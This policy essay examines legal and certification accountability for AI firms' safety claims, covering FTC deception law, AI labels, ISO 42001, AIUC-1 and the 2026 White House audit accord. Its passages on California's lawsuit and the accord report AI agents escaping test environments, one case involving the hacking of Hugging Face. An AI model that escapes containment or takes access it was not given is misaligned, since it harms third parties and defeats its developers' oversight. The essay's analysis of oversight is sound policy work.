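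Once the Commission has made a formal request under the Act, it can fine a company for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. A company that leaves out an inconvenient test result therefore faces the same maximum fine as one that invents a good result. The OECD, by contrast, can only remove an unresponsive company from its list.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

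The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, doesn't need an AI law to act against a company that misleads its customers. Under its 1983 policy on deception, it has to show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose Larkfield's website says that outside experts test every model before release, but the company launches version 4 without such a test. The statement is now false, and if business customers chose Larkfield partly because of it, the FTC could argue that the company deceived them. It doesn't matter that no law required Larkfield to test the model or make the statement.

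The FTC has long used this reasoning for promises about privacy and security. In 2020 it alleged that the video service Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for years while keeping the keys that would let it read customers' meetings. Zoom paid no fine, but the settlement required it to set up a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. In January 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that breaking their promises about customers' data could also violate the law.

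Frontier safety promises are harder cases. Few people subscribe to a chatbot because of its developer's threshold for biological weapons, so a company could argue that the promise didn't affect their choice, though that argument would be weaker for a hospital or a bank that asked about safety before buying. Wording also matters, because a promise to "work towards" responsible sharing of incidents is very difficult to break, whereas a claim that "we test every model" can be false. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power was specific enough, but the FTC would still have to show that customers cared about it.

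It is even harder to punish a company for staying silent. In 1984 the FTC decided a case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel at a driver who opened the tank. The company had known of the danger and failed to warn farmers adequately. The FTC found this unfair but held that merely saying nothing was not deceptive. A half-truth can be deceptive, because it is a true statement that misleads by what it leaves out.

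The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), ruling that a half-truth can break an important rule on securities fraud but silence alone can't. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

The distinction applies to gloss-over disclosure. If Larkfield publishes an annual report on eight of its ten commitments and never mentions outside testing, it may not have broken deception law. If it calls the same report "How we kept our promises", readers will probably assume it kept all ten, and the omission becomes part of a misleading claim.

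#### Exaggerated claims about AI

The FTC's case against DoNotPay, an American company that sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer", concerned ordinary exaggeration. In September 2024, the agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had no lawyers on staff or retainer to check the quality of its legal work. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The FTC made the order final in early 2025.

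The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, brought a similar case against Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, in March 2024. Delphia had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI used clients' data to choose investments. According to the SEC, Delphia had no such system and kept making the claim even after admitting this to SEC examiners in 2021. Delphia agreed to pay a $225,000 penalty to settle the case.

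Both companies had exaggerated what their products could do, rather than broken a safety commitment. Such exaggerations are much easier to connect to a customer's decision to pay. The FTC came closer to safety commitments in December 2024, when it accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial-recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. That claim concerned a possible harm, but it still described a product on sale. Holding a developer to a promise about how it will test future models would go further.

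#### The investigations of 2026

The FTC may be considering that step. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October it had demanded documents from both companies over recent safety incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). A subpoena is not an accusation, and the FTC may yet decide that the incidents did not harm consumers in a way the law covers.

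California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, after OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told the company.

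The state's case depends partly on OpenAI's repeated public assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. In its complaint, the state calls these statements misleading because OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

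OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri added that the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other laboratories may well have the same problem, but that is a weak answer to a charge of deception, because OpenAI is answerable for what it told its own customers.

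The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The choice is understandable because SB 53's ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risks and the company's framework. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the unfair competition law as deliberately broad, covering unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices of any kind. The state can use that law without showing that more than 50 lives were at stake.

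The suit also shows that an investigation can expose what public reporting omitted. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI's communications with the attorney general. But the state complains that the company answered its subpoenas largely with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. Subpoena power is better than a voluntary form, but a determined company can still answer slowly and incompletely, at least until a court intervenes.

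Other states are using consumer law against OpenAI. Florida sued in June over the company's statements about ChatGPT, and Boone counts at least eight states whose suits allege that the chatbot harmed children or deceived adults. These cases concern a product that people already use, so they are closer to traditional consumer protection than a case about a test environment is.

### The EU's rule for green labels

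Consumer law can also regulate the labels that companies use to advertise their promises. The EU directive on sustainability labels, which has applied to traders since 27 September 2026, requires each label to come from a public authority or be based on a certification scheme. The scheme must be open to all traders on fair terms and include independent monitoring, consultation with experts and other interested parties on its requirements, and a procedure for suspending or withdrawing the label.

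Applied to AI, these rules would remove badges that companies award to themselves. They might not remove the OECD's brand, even though nobody verifies the reports behind it. If legislators treated the OECD as a public authority, its brand could qualify without outside monitoring. To prevent this, an AI version of the rules would need to require independent checks for public labels too.

The directive's rule on future promises is perhaps an even better model. A company that advertises its future environmental performance must have clear, public and verifiable commitments, set out in a realistic plan with measurable targets and deadlines. An independent expert must check progress regularly and make the findings available to consumers. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI could have advertised its 20% pledge only with a stated amount of computing power, a timetable and regular outside reports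 on how much the safety team had received. This information would have quickly settled the dispute over whether OpenAI kept its promise.

### Does liability make companies promise less?

Companies can respond to all these rules by making fewer promises, or vaguer ones. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives them a reason to do so, because OpenAI's main defence relied on ambiguous wording in its framework. If the framework had clearly required the safeguards for every model with high cyber capability, the company's defence would have been much weaker.

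Companies wrote vague commitments long before they faced legal penalties, so liability did not create the habit. The White House commitments used many phrases such as "commit generally", and the companies that answered the OECD's questionnaire avoided specifics even though they risked nothing worse than removal from a list. xAI published its softened framework nearly six weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, though the bill was already before the legislature and xAI may have been preparing for it.

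The effect also depends on what a company gains by saying nothing:

| | False or misleading statement | Omission | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Banned, unless reasonable and made in good faith | A violation if the law requires the item | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Banned in similar terms | A violation if the law requires the item | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
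| EU AI Act | Punishable in answers to formal requests | Equally punishable in answers to formal requests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FTC's law on deception | Deceptive if it matters to customers | Usually deceptive only as part of a half-truth | Usually no fine for a first violation |

The objection is most convincing for deception law, because a company that promises nothing has no promise to break. SB 53 requires companies to address ten subjects but leaves them free to be vague. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to adopt a voluntary plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and not to violate the plan or lie about it. He was criticizing OpenAI for missing such a low standard, but his description also shows how easily a company could lower the standard further. Vague drafting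 helps a company much less under the EU's Act, which requires it to reduce serious risks whether or not it has promised to.

Losing some promises may be useful. If Larkfield deletes a pledge of annual audits because its lawyers realise that nobody has arranged any, customers are better informed than before. The harm comes when sincere companies drop ambitious promises for fear of narrowly missing them. California's good-faith exemption protects such a company if it honestly misstates its compliance, but not if it breaks a strict rule it set itself, even once. Legislators could let that company correct a minor breach that it reports itself, while keeping the full penalty for one that it conceals.

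They could also give companies less reason to be vague. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance contract against the insurer that wrote it, and a similar rule for safety frameworks would have counted OpenAI's "ambiguous" wording against the company. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would go further by setting minimum standards for the content of large developers' frameworks. A company could then no longer reduce its legal risk simply by lowering its own standards.

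## Labels and certificates for AI products and companies

SB 53 and the EU's rules for systemic-risk models apply to a few very large developers. Many more companies sell products built on AI, and a hospital or bank that buys one may want some proof that it is sound. Several organisations now sell labels and certificates to provide it. Each had to turn a broad principle into questions an assessor can answer.

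### From transparency to a letter grade

The AI Ethics Impact Group's four levels, known as the VCIO model after their initials, come from a 2020 report led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. One path through the model, starting from transparency, runs as follows:

- Value: transparency, meaning that people can explain and interpret the system, including its data and model.
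- Criterion: the developer discloses where its data sets come from.
- Indicator: "Is the data's origin documented?"
- Observables: at best, the developer logs all training and operating data and tracks each version. In the middle, an intermediary such as the data supplier keeps the logs. At worst, nobody logs or documents the data.

The assessor picks the observable that matches the evidence. Transparency has 12 indicators, one of which covers who can get information about the data and the model, with answers ranging from everyone to nobody.

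The AI Ethics Impact Group borrowed the letters of energy labels to turn these answers into a grade, with A for a value that the system fulfils almost completely and G for the worst result. It considered either averaging the answers, as schools do with marks, or setting minimum requirements for each letter, as in ratings of water quality, where a bad phosphate level lowers the rating however good the salt level is.

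The group recommended minimum requirements because it considered every indicator necessary. For example, checking a system for bias is useless if the developer ignores the results.

A company's grade can depend heavily on whether the scheme averages its answers or sets minimum requirements. Suppose Larkfield gets the best answer on 11 of the 12 transparency indicators but keeps no record of where its training data came from. If an A is worth 7 points and a G is worth 1, Larkfield's average is (11 × 7 + 1) / 12 = 6.5, halfway between a B and an A. If the scheme requires some record of the data for any grade above G, Larkfield gets a G. Minimum requirements make it much harder to hide one bad answer behind many good ones. But they also give Larkfield little reason to improve anything else until it fixes its records. The group suggested rewarding such improvements by adding a plus sign to the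 grade.

The label would show a letter grade each for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. A system's suitability also depends on its use, because the same recommendation algorithm could choose clothing advertisements or decide who gets access to a medicine. The group therefore added a second step that sorts uses into five classes by how much harm the system could do and how far people depend on its decisions. Class 0 needs no rating, and class 4 covers uses such as autonomous weapons, for which the group would not permit AI at all. For a use in class 2, a regulator might demand at least a B for every value.

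### What became of the model

The 2020 report did not define the grades. Its tables were examples too rough for direct use, and it left the minimum requirements to negotiation among everyone concerned. VDE (2022) then announced plans for a specification with a scale from A to G. *Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben, 2023) dates the resulting AI Trust Standard and Label to April 2022.

The specification, VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, covers five values. It drops environmental sustainability and replaces justice with fairness. It has detailed rules for combining indicators, including some that assessors may skip, and provides for a partial label. VDE was still presenting it on its website in July 2026 as a way to make a system's trustworthiness understandable.

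That is a modest outcome for a model whose creators imagined a rating recognised worldwide and shoppers filtering product catalogues by grade. One obstacle is that energy labels rest on a physical measurement, while most VCIO indicators need someone's judgement. Another is that the law requires manufacturers to put energy labels on appliances, so customers can see the bad grades as well as the good ones. If an AI label is voluntary, a company that gets an F can leave it off the product. Customers will then mostly see As and Bs, which is selective disclosure even if every grade is correct.

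### The Digital Trust Label

The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation in Geneva, launched its Digital Trust Label in January 2022. On its *Digital Trust Label* page, the foundation compares the label to an organic food label combined with a nutrition facts table, because it shows that a service has met mandatory criteria and gives users plain-language information about the service.

A company applies for the Digital Trust Label for one digital service, such as an app. According to SGS's *Digital Trust Label Certification*, the service has to meet 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. SGS, a Swiss testing and certification company, audits the service, and a panel of experts reviews the findings. The label has no grades. The panel awards it only if the service meets every criterion, so a company can't make up for weak data protection with excellent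 security.

The label wasn't designed only for AI. The foundation added AI criteria in 2024 and drafted them with generative AI in mind because providers were under so much pressure to build it into their services, according to Swiss Digital Initiative's *2024 Digital Trust Criteria Catalogue* (2024). The label lasts three years, and SGS's outline of the process includes no retest in that time. Three years may be reasonable for a service that changes slowly, but a company could replace the language model behind a chatbot several times before the label expires.

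The foundation handed the whole scheme to SGS in January 2025. In *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025), SGS names Swisscom, Swiss Post, Swiss Re and Cisco among the early adopters and promises to expand the label internationally. SGS had long been the scheme's auditing partner, so it now both runs the label and audits the services that apply for it. A green label organised like this would probably fail the EU directive's independence test.

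### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation handles AI. The organisation repeatedly plans how to manage its risks, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in the standard under nine objectives. The organisation has to assess its risks and the impact of any system that could seriously affect people or society.

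An independent certification body audits the organisation. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for the certifiers' competence and impartiality (summarised in iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has a better-developed system for overseeing certifiers than the other schemes described here.

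ISO/IEC 42001 is much less specific about what AI systems must be able to do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares four AI standards, points out that it does not mention hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The closest control requires organisations to define and document how they verify and validate their systems, but does not prescribe any test.

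The certificate also has limited legal value in Europe, because it does not create a presumption that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the standard could not easily create one, because it manages risk to the organisation itself while the Act is meant to protect people outside it. This overstates the difference a little, since the standard does require some assessment of effects on outsiders. Still, an organisation could reasonably rank a lawsuit above a harm that nobody is likely to sue over, and an auditor who checks only that the organisation ranked its risks might not object.

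### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also sells insurance against the damage agents cause. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

A company first chooses which agent to certify. AIUC and an outside auditor gather evidence about the company's policies and safeguards, and AIUC attacks the agent to test for problems such as leaked data, hallucinations and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions trick an agent into disobeying its owner. The whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which sells customer-service agents. The certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the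 agent goes through new technical tests at least every three months.

Quarterly testing is the scheme's greatest strength. Suppose Larkfield's customer-service agent passes on 1 March and the company changes the underlying model on 10 March. Under AIUC-1 the next test should come by 1 June, so customers would rely on an outdated result for up to 12 weeks. With a three-year label and no retest, they might rely on one for almost three years. A quarter is still a long time for a product that can change overnight, and the automatic lapse that Brundage and colleagues propose would close the gap.

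The scheme's weakness is that AIUC has so many roles in it. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, whereas outside bodies accredit the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

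AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. This is a fair point, and few certifiers have a similar stake. But the incentive applies only to losses that the insurance covers. AIUC loses nothing if an agent gives thousands of people slightly bad advice and none of them makes a claim.

Another conflict of interest is that AIUC partly tests its own advice. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC's team helps a vendor find and fix gaps in its safeguards before testing the result. Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against the standard, says it only assesses and does not consult. This reduces the conflict, but the vendor chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

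Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define an "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. A company with five agents could certify the safest one and put the badge at the bottom of its website. He advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

Demand for AIUC-1 seems to be growing. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, began letting companies in its public registry show the AIUC-1 mark beside their entries. On 19 October *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported a joint certification by AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, a widely used report on how service companies protect data. The AICPA's involvement could give AIUC some of the outside authority that Zeltser found missing. A month later the accounting-software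 company BlackLine said it was the first platform of its kind to earn AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

### Comparing the schemes

| | What it examines | Who examines it | How long it lasts | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Trust Label | One digital service, against 35 criteria | SGS audits, and an expert panel decides | Three years | The label and plain-language facts about the service |
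| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | An accredited certification body | Typically three years, with annual audits | The certificate, if the company publishes it or joins a registry |
| AIUC-1 | One or more chosen AI agents and the controls around them | AIUC tests, and an accredited auditor reviews the evidence | 12 months, with tests at least every three months | A badge and sometimes a registry entry; buyers have to ask for the report |

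None of the three gives the public as much detail as Wang and colleagues, who published a reason for every score. A buyer can ask for an AIUC-1 report during a sale, but a patient whose hospital uses the certified agent probably can't.

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 as a testing framework and set of software tools. Companies used it to test their own systems, which ISO/IEC would call a first-party check. It produced a report but set no pass mark, so a company couldn't present the result as a certificate of safety without misdescribing it. The disadvantage was that a company could keep a bad report to itself.

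### A certificate for a process, read as proof of a safe model

On 13 January 2025 Anthropic (2025) published an announcement headed "Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI". The company states in the first sentence that the accredited certificate is for its AI management system. It then describes the certificate as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and reduce risks, and says that achieving certification underscores its commitment to AI safety.

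The certificate covers Anthropic's policies and processes for managing its AI. The company can hold it without any auditor having judged whether its AI model, Claude, is safe. The certificate does not show how often Claude gives dangerous answers, or whether a new version behaves worse than the last. Anthropic did not claim otherwise, but a busy customer who sees "certification", "responsible AI" and "safety" on one page could easily think an auditor had found Claude safe.

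Suppose the AI company Larkfield has a written procedure that allows it to release a model if fewer than 10% of testers' attempts to get instructions for a crime succeed. Testers succeed in 9% of attempts with version 4, so Larkfield releases it and files the results. A rival sets its limit at 0.1% and meets it. Both companies assessed the risk, set a limit, tested against it and kept records, so an auditor could find that both had followed their procedures. Their certificates would look the same, although Larkfield's model is at least 90 times as likely to give the instructions.

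Some certificates include a warning against using them to label products. One that the Copenhagen company Auditdata (2026) received in April 2026 states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". It covers the company's use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work. Customers would learn this only by opening the certificate, because these details don't fit on a logo.

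A certificate's scope can also leave out part of a company's business. When Amazon's cloud division, AWS, received its certificate in November 2024, it listed four covered services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Customers using other Amazon AI services at that time could not rely on the certificate. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later without any findings.

Process certificates still have some value. No test can cover every way a model might do harm, and a company with good routines is more likely to notice a new problem and deal with it. An outside audit of those routines is also better evidence than the company's own assurance. The AI Ethics Impact Group thought process checks suited values that people interpret differently, but warned that relying on them alone could encourage "fig leaf behaviour", especially by large companies with well-staffed compliance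 departments. It wanted assessors to examine both the process and the system.

Registries help people check whether a certificate exists. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has shown the company's entry for ISO/IEC 42001 since October 2025. A registry that also displayed each certificate's scope in a plain sentence, such as "covers how the company manages AI; no model was tested for safety", would prevent most of the confusion about what certificates cover, with very little effort.

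### A charter that nobody checks

Some schemes require less than any of these. Litig, a British legal technology group, has an AI Transparency Charter for organisations that make or use AI for legal work. Signatories promise to be open about their AI, but no outsider checks whether they are. As with the OECD's HAIP brand, a signature shows that an organisation made the promise.

A charter like this can still be useful because its readers are unusually well placed to enforce it. If Larkfield signs and then tries to sell a contract-review tool to a law firm, the firm can ask which model the tool uses, how Larkfield tested it and how often it misses a clause. The firm can refuse to buy if the answers are vague, or write them into the contract so that it has a legal remedy if one is false. A member of the public whose lawyer uses the tool has none of these options, and the charter offers them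 little beyond the signatory's reputation.

In February 2024 the Forum on Information and Democracy, an international body concerned with how technology affects public debate, proposed voluntary certification for AI that serves the public interest, modelled on the Fairtrade mark. Companies would still choose whether to take part, as they do with Litig's charter, but the design is stronger because they would have to satisfy an outside party before displaying the mark.

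Defining the public interest would be harder. A news publisher might want a chatbot to send readers to its articles, while readers might prefer a complete answer without a link. Both could say their preference is good for democracy. The VCIO model doesn't settle such disagreements, but it would require the scheme's designers to choose an indicator and defend it. Litig's charter can leave the same questions open because no assessor has to answer yes or no.

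Voluntary certification also leaves out the companies that most need checking. A developer whose business depends on holding users' attention regardless of the consequences is unlikely to apply for a public-interest mark. Customers might come to distrust products without one, as some shoppers distrust uncertified coffee, but only if they recognise the mark and care about what it stands for.

### Do labels change what people trust?

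Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, studied how people respond to such labels. They interviewed 12 people, including students, a waitress and a retired teacher, and then surveyed 302 people chosen to match the Swiss census. The survey covered three low-stakes uses of AI (music recommendations, route planning and price comparison) and three high-stakes ones (medical diagnosis, hiring and loans). It measured how much respondents trusted the AI and how willing they were to use it.

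Labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI, whether the stakes were low or high. The effect was stronger in high-stakes cases, where people also more strongly preferred having a label. In the interviews, labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about how well the model worked were harder to address.

The mix of methods is a strength because the interviews help explain the numbers. But the participants responded to descriptions of AI and had no diagnosis or loan of their own at stake. The study also measured whether people trusted the AI, not whether it deserved their trust, so the results can't show that labels helped people choose better systems.

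*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and calls the evidence on labels mixed. It cites a 2024 study that found no effect from AI certification labels, and an earlier one that found no effect from labels at all, perhaps because participants didn't know what the labels meant. Who issues the label may also matter. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), practitioners had mixed feelings about companies certifying themselves, and one wanted a central authority so that companies could not make up their own labels.

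Research from 2020 cited in that review suggests that a label raises trust in a system only if the system's trustworthiness is below a certain level. If so, labels raise trust most for the least trustworthy systems. This would be welcome if developers had to improve such systems to get the label, but dangerous if they could get it without improving them.

### How a poorly earned label does harm

When people trust an AI system more, they check its work less. Suppose a hospital uses Larkfield's software to read 1,000 scans, and the software gets 50 wrong. Doctors double-check a random half of the results and catch every error in that half, so about 25 errors get through.

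Larkfield then obtains a label, and the reassured doctors check only 20% of the results. What happens next depends on what Larkfield did to earn it:

| | Error rate | Share of results checked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 5% | 50% | 25 |
| Label that required real improvement | 2% | 20% | 16 |
| Label that required no improvement | 5% | 20% | 40 |

The poorly earned label raises the number of missed errors by 60%, although the software is as good as before. To leave patients no worse off, Larkfield would have to cut its error rate from 5% to 3.125%, which would bring missed errors back to 25 (1,000 × 0.03125 × 0.8). If earning the label led Larkfield to cut the rate only to 4%, the software would be better, but 32 errors would still be missed.

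These numbers are invented, and too little trust also does harm. Doctors who check fewer scans have more time for patients, and a hospital that distrusts good software may stick with a worse method. But the calculation shows why it matters that Scharowski and colleagues found the strongest effect in high-stakes uses. People respond most to a label where misplaced trust does the most harm, so a weak label for medical software can do much more damage than one for a music app.

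An undeserved label also hurts developers that earned theirs, because certificates can become a "market for lemons" too. Suppose a demanding certificate costs a company $200,000 in testing and repairs, and an easy one costs $20,000. If hospitals can't tell the two apart, the company that chose the demanding one gains no advantage with them for the extra $180,000. Its managers may well choose the easy one next time.

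## The 2026 White House accord and the question of who may audit

The largest American AI developers are now hiring outside auditors for their own safety controls, and no rule governs whom they may hire. They made this promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

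*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed the accord, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024.

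### Four layers of control

The accord consists of one page of text and one of signatures. The American Presidency Project, an online archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has a copy. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
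- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The controls must also prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. In the preceding months, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments.

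The structure improves on the White House commitments of 2023. Some of those also called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Under the 2026 accord, the auditor at least has a defined task and a board committee to report to.

However, the task depends on the words "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If Larkfield, the invented developer, builds a filter to stop half of all requests for help with cyberattacks, and the filter stops half, an auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended. The auditor would need a separate standard to conclude that half is too few.

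The accord also doesn't define an independent board committee, which matters most in a company with a dominant owner. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who press him too hard. A committee there could still be useful, since directors who have read a bad audit report can't later claim they didn't know about the problems, but its independence would depend partly on his choosing not to replace its members.

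### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump expected market pressure to enforce it. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters, and said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

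The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Rivals have the expertise to judge each other's controls, and each has something to lose if another causes a disaster that leads to tougher laws. But they also share an interest in standards that all six can easily meet.

Trump also argued that AI models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. That is a fair description, but it fits awkwardly with an accord that relies on outsiders to examine them.

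The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the companies commit to them regardless. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference vague and reports that the participants read the accord differently. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes, with Congress at an impasse.

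The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation under the accord will need the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight. Existing law may provide a little of that backing, since regulators could treat a false claim about an independent audit as deception. They would have a much harder case against a company that hired a weak auditor and described the work accurately.

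### The deadlines

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December 2026, after the six companies met with the administration's AI task force, the White House published five commitments with deadlines. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, which names SpaceX in place of xAI, both of which Musk runs.

| Deadline | What each company committed to | What this leaves open |
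|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, powers and distance from the staff who build products |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor examines and when the work must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls have to work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the minimum is and whether outsiders can read it |
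| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance | Whether the committee meets, since the company only has to try |

These deadlines are close and specific, so it should be easy to notice if a company misses one. The accord's signatories have three months to hire an auditor, whereas companies had nine months under the Seoul commitments just to publish a document.

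As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Larkfield could meet such a hiring deadline by signing a contract on 30 December for an audit that begins in 2028. Even a prompt auditor would face a problem, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls. An auditor hired before the standards exist may be able to improve them by pointing out what it could never test. It may also end up auditing against rules that it helped to write, or that its client wrote with the audit in mind.

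None of the five commitments sets criteria for the audit or requires the company to publish the findings or name the auditor. The roadmap is the only item companies have to announce. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap by requiring the developers it covers to summarise, in their public reports on new frontier models, how far outside evaluators were involved, though such a summary provides much less information than the auditor's own report would.

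Anyone who later scores the six companies, as Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 signatories, could therefore record whether each has hired an external auditor, if the companies confirm it. It would be more useful to ask whether each company has named the auditor, published the scope and criteria, set a completion date and promised to release the findings, because a company could meet its deadline without doing any of these.

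### The government's unpublished framework

Auditors could borrow the federal government's criteria if they were public. The administration has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, but had not published it by 9 September. That day, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. The coalition of advocates objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems, and wanted the framework to be public and openly developed.

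The request had some support from people who generally prefer less regulation. In the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian think tank, says that a voluntary and unpublished testing framework won't reassure anyone. He faults the White House for overlooking what the regulation is meant to achieve.

The government has reasonable grounds for keeping some tests secret. A developer that knows the exact questions can train a model to pass them, and publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could be dangerous. But the government could publish the subjects it tests, the threshold for concern and the consequences of a bad result without releasing the questions. Private auditors working under the accord could then use the same thresholds, and readers could compare their findings across companies.

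### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord doesn't specify which conditions make an auditor "independent". The term could mean that the auditor owns no shares in the company, earns no other income from it, did not help design its controls, or is free to publish a bad result. A firm could meet one of these conditions and fail the others.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who qualifies to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which audits companies against AIUC-1.

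Deciding who is qualified to audit is as difficult as deciding who is independent. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while professional auditors know how to examine an organisation's controls and judge evidence. Desai argues that companies need both kinds of expertise and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. An accountant might confirm that a company ran every planned test for cyberattacks without noticing that the tests were too easy, and a skilled hacker might break the model without checking whether managers had read earlier warnings.

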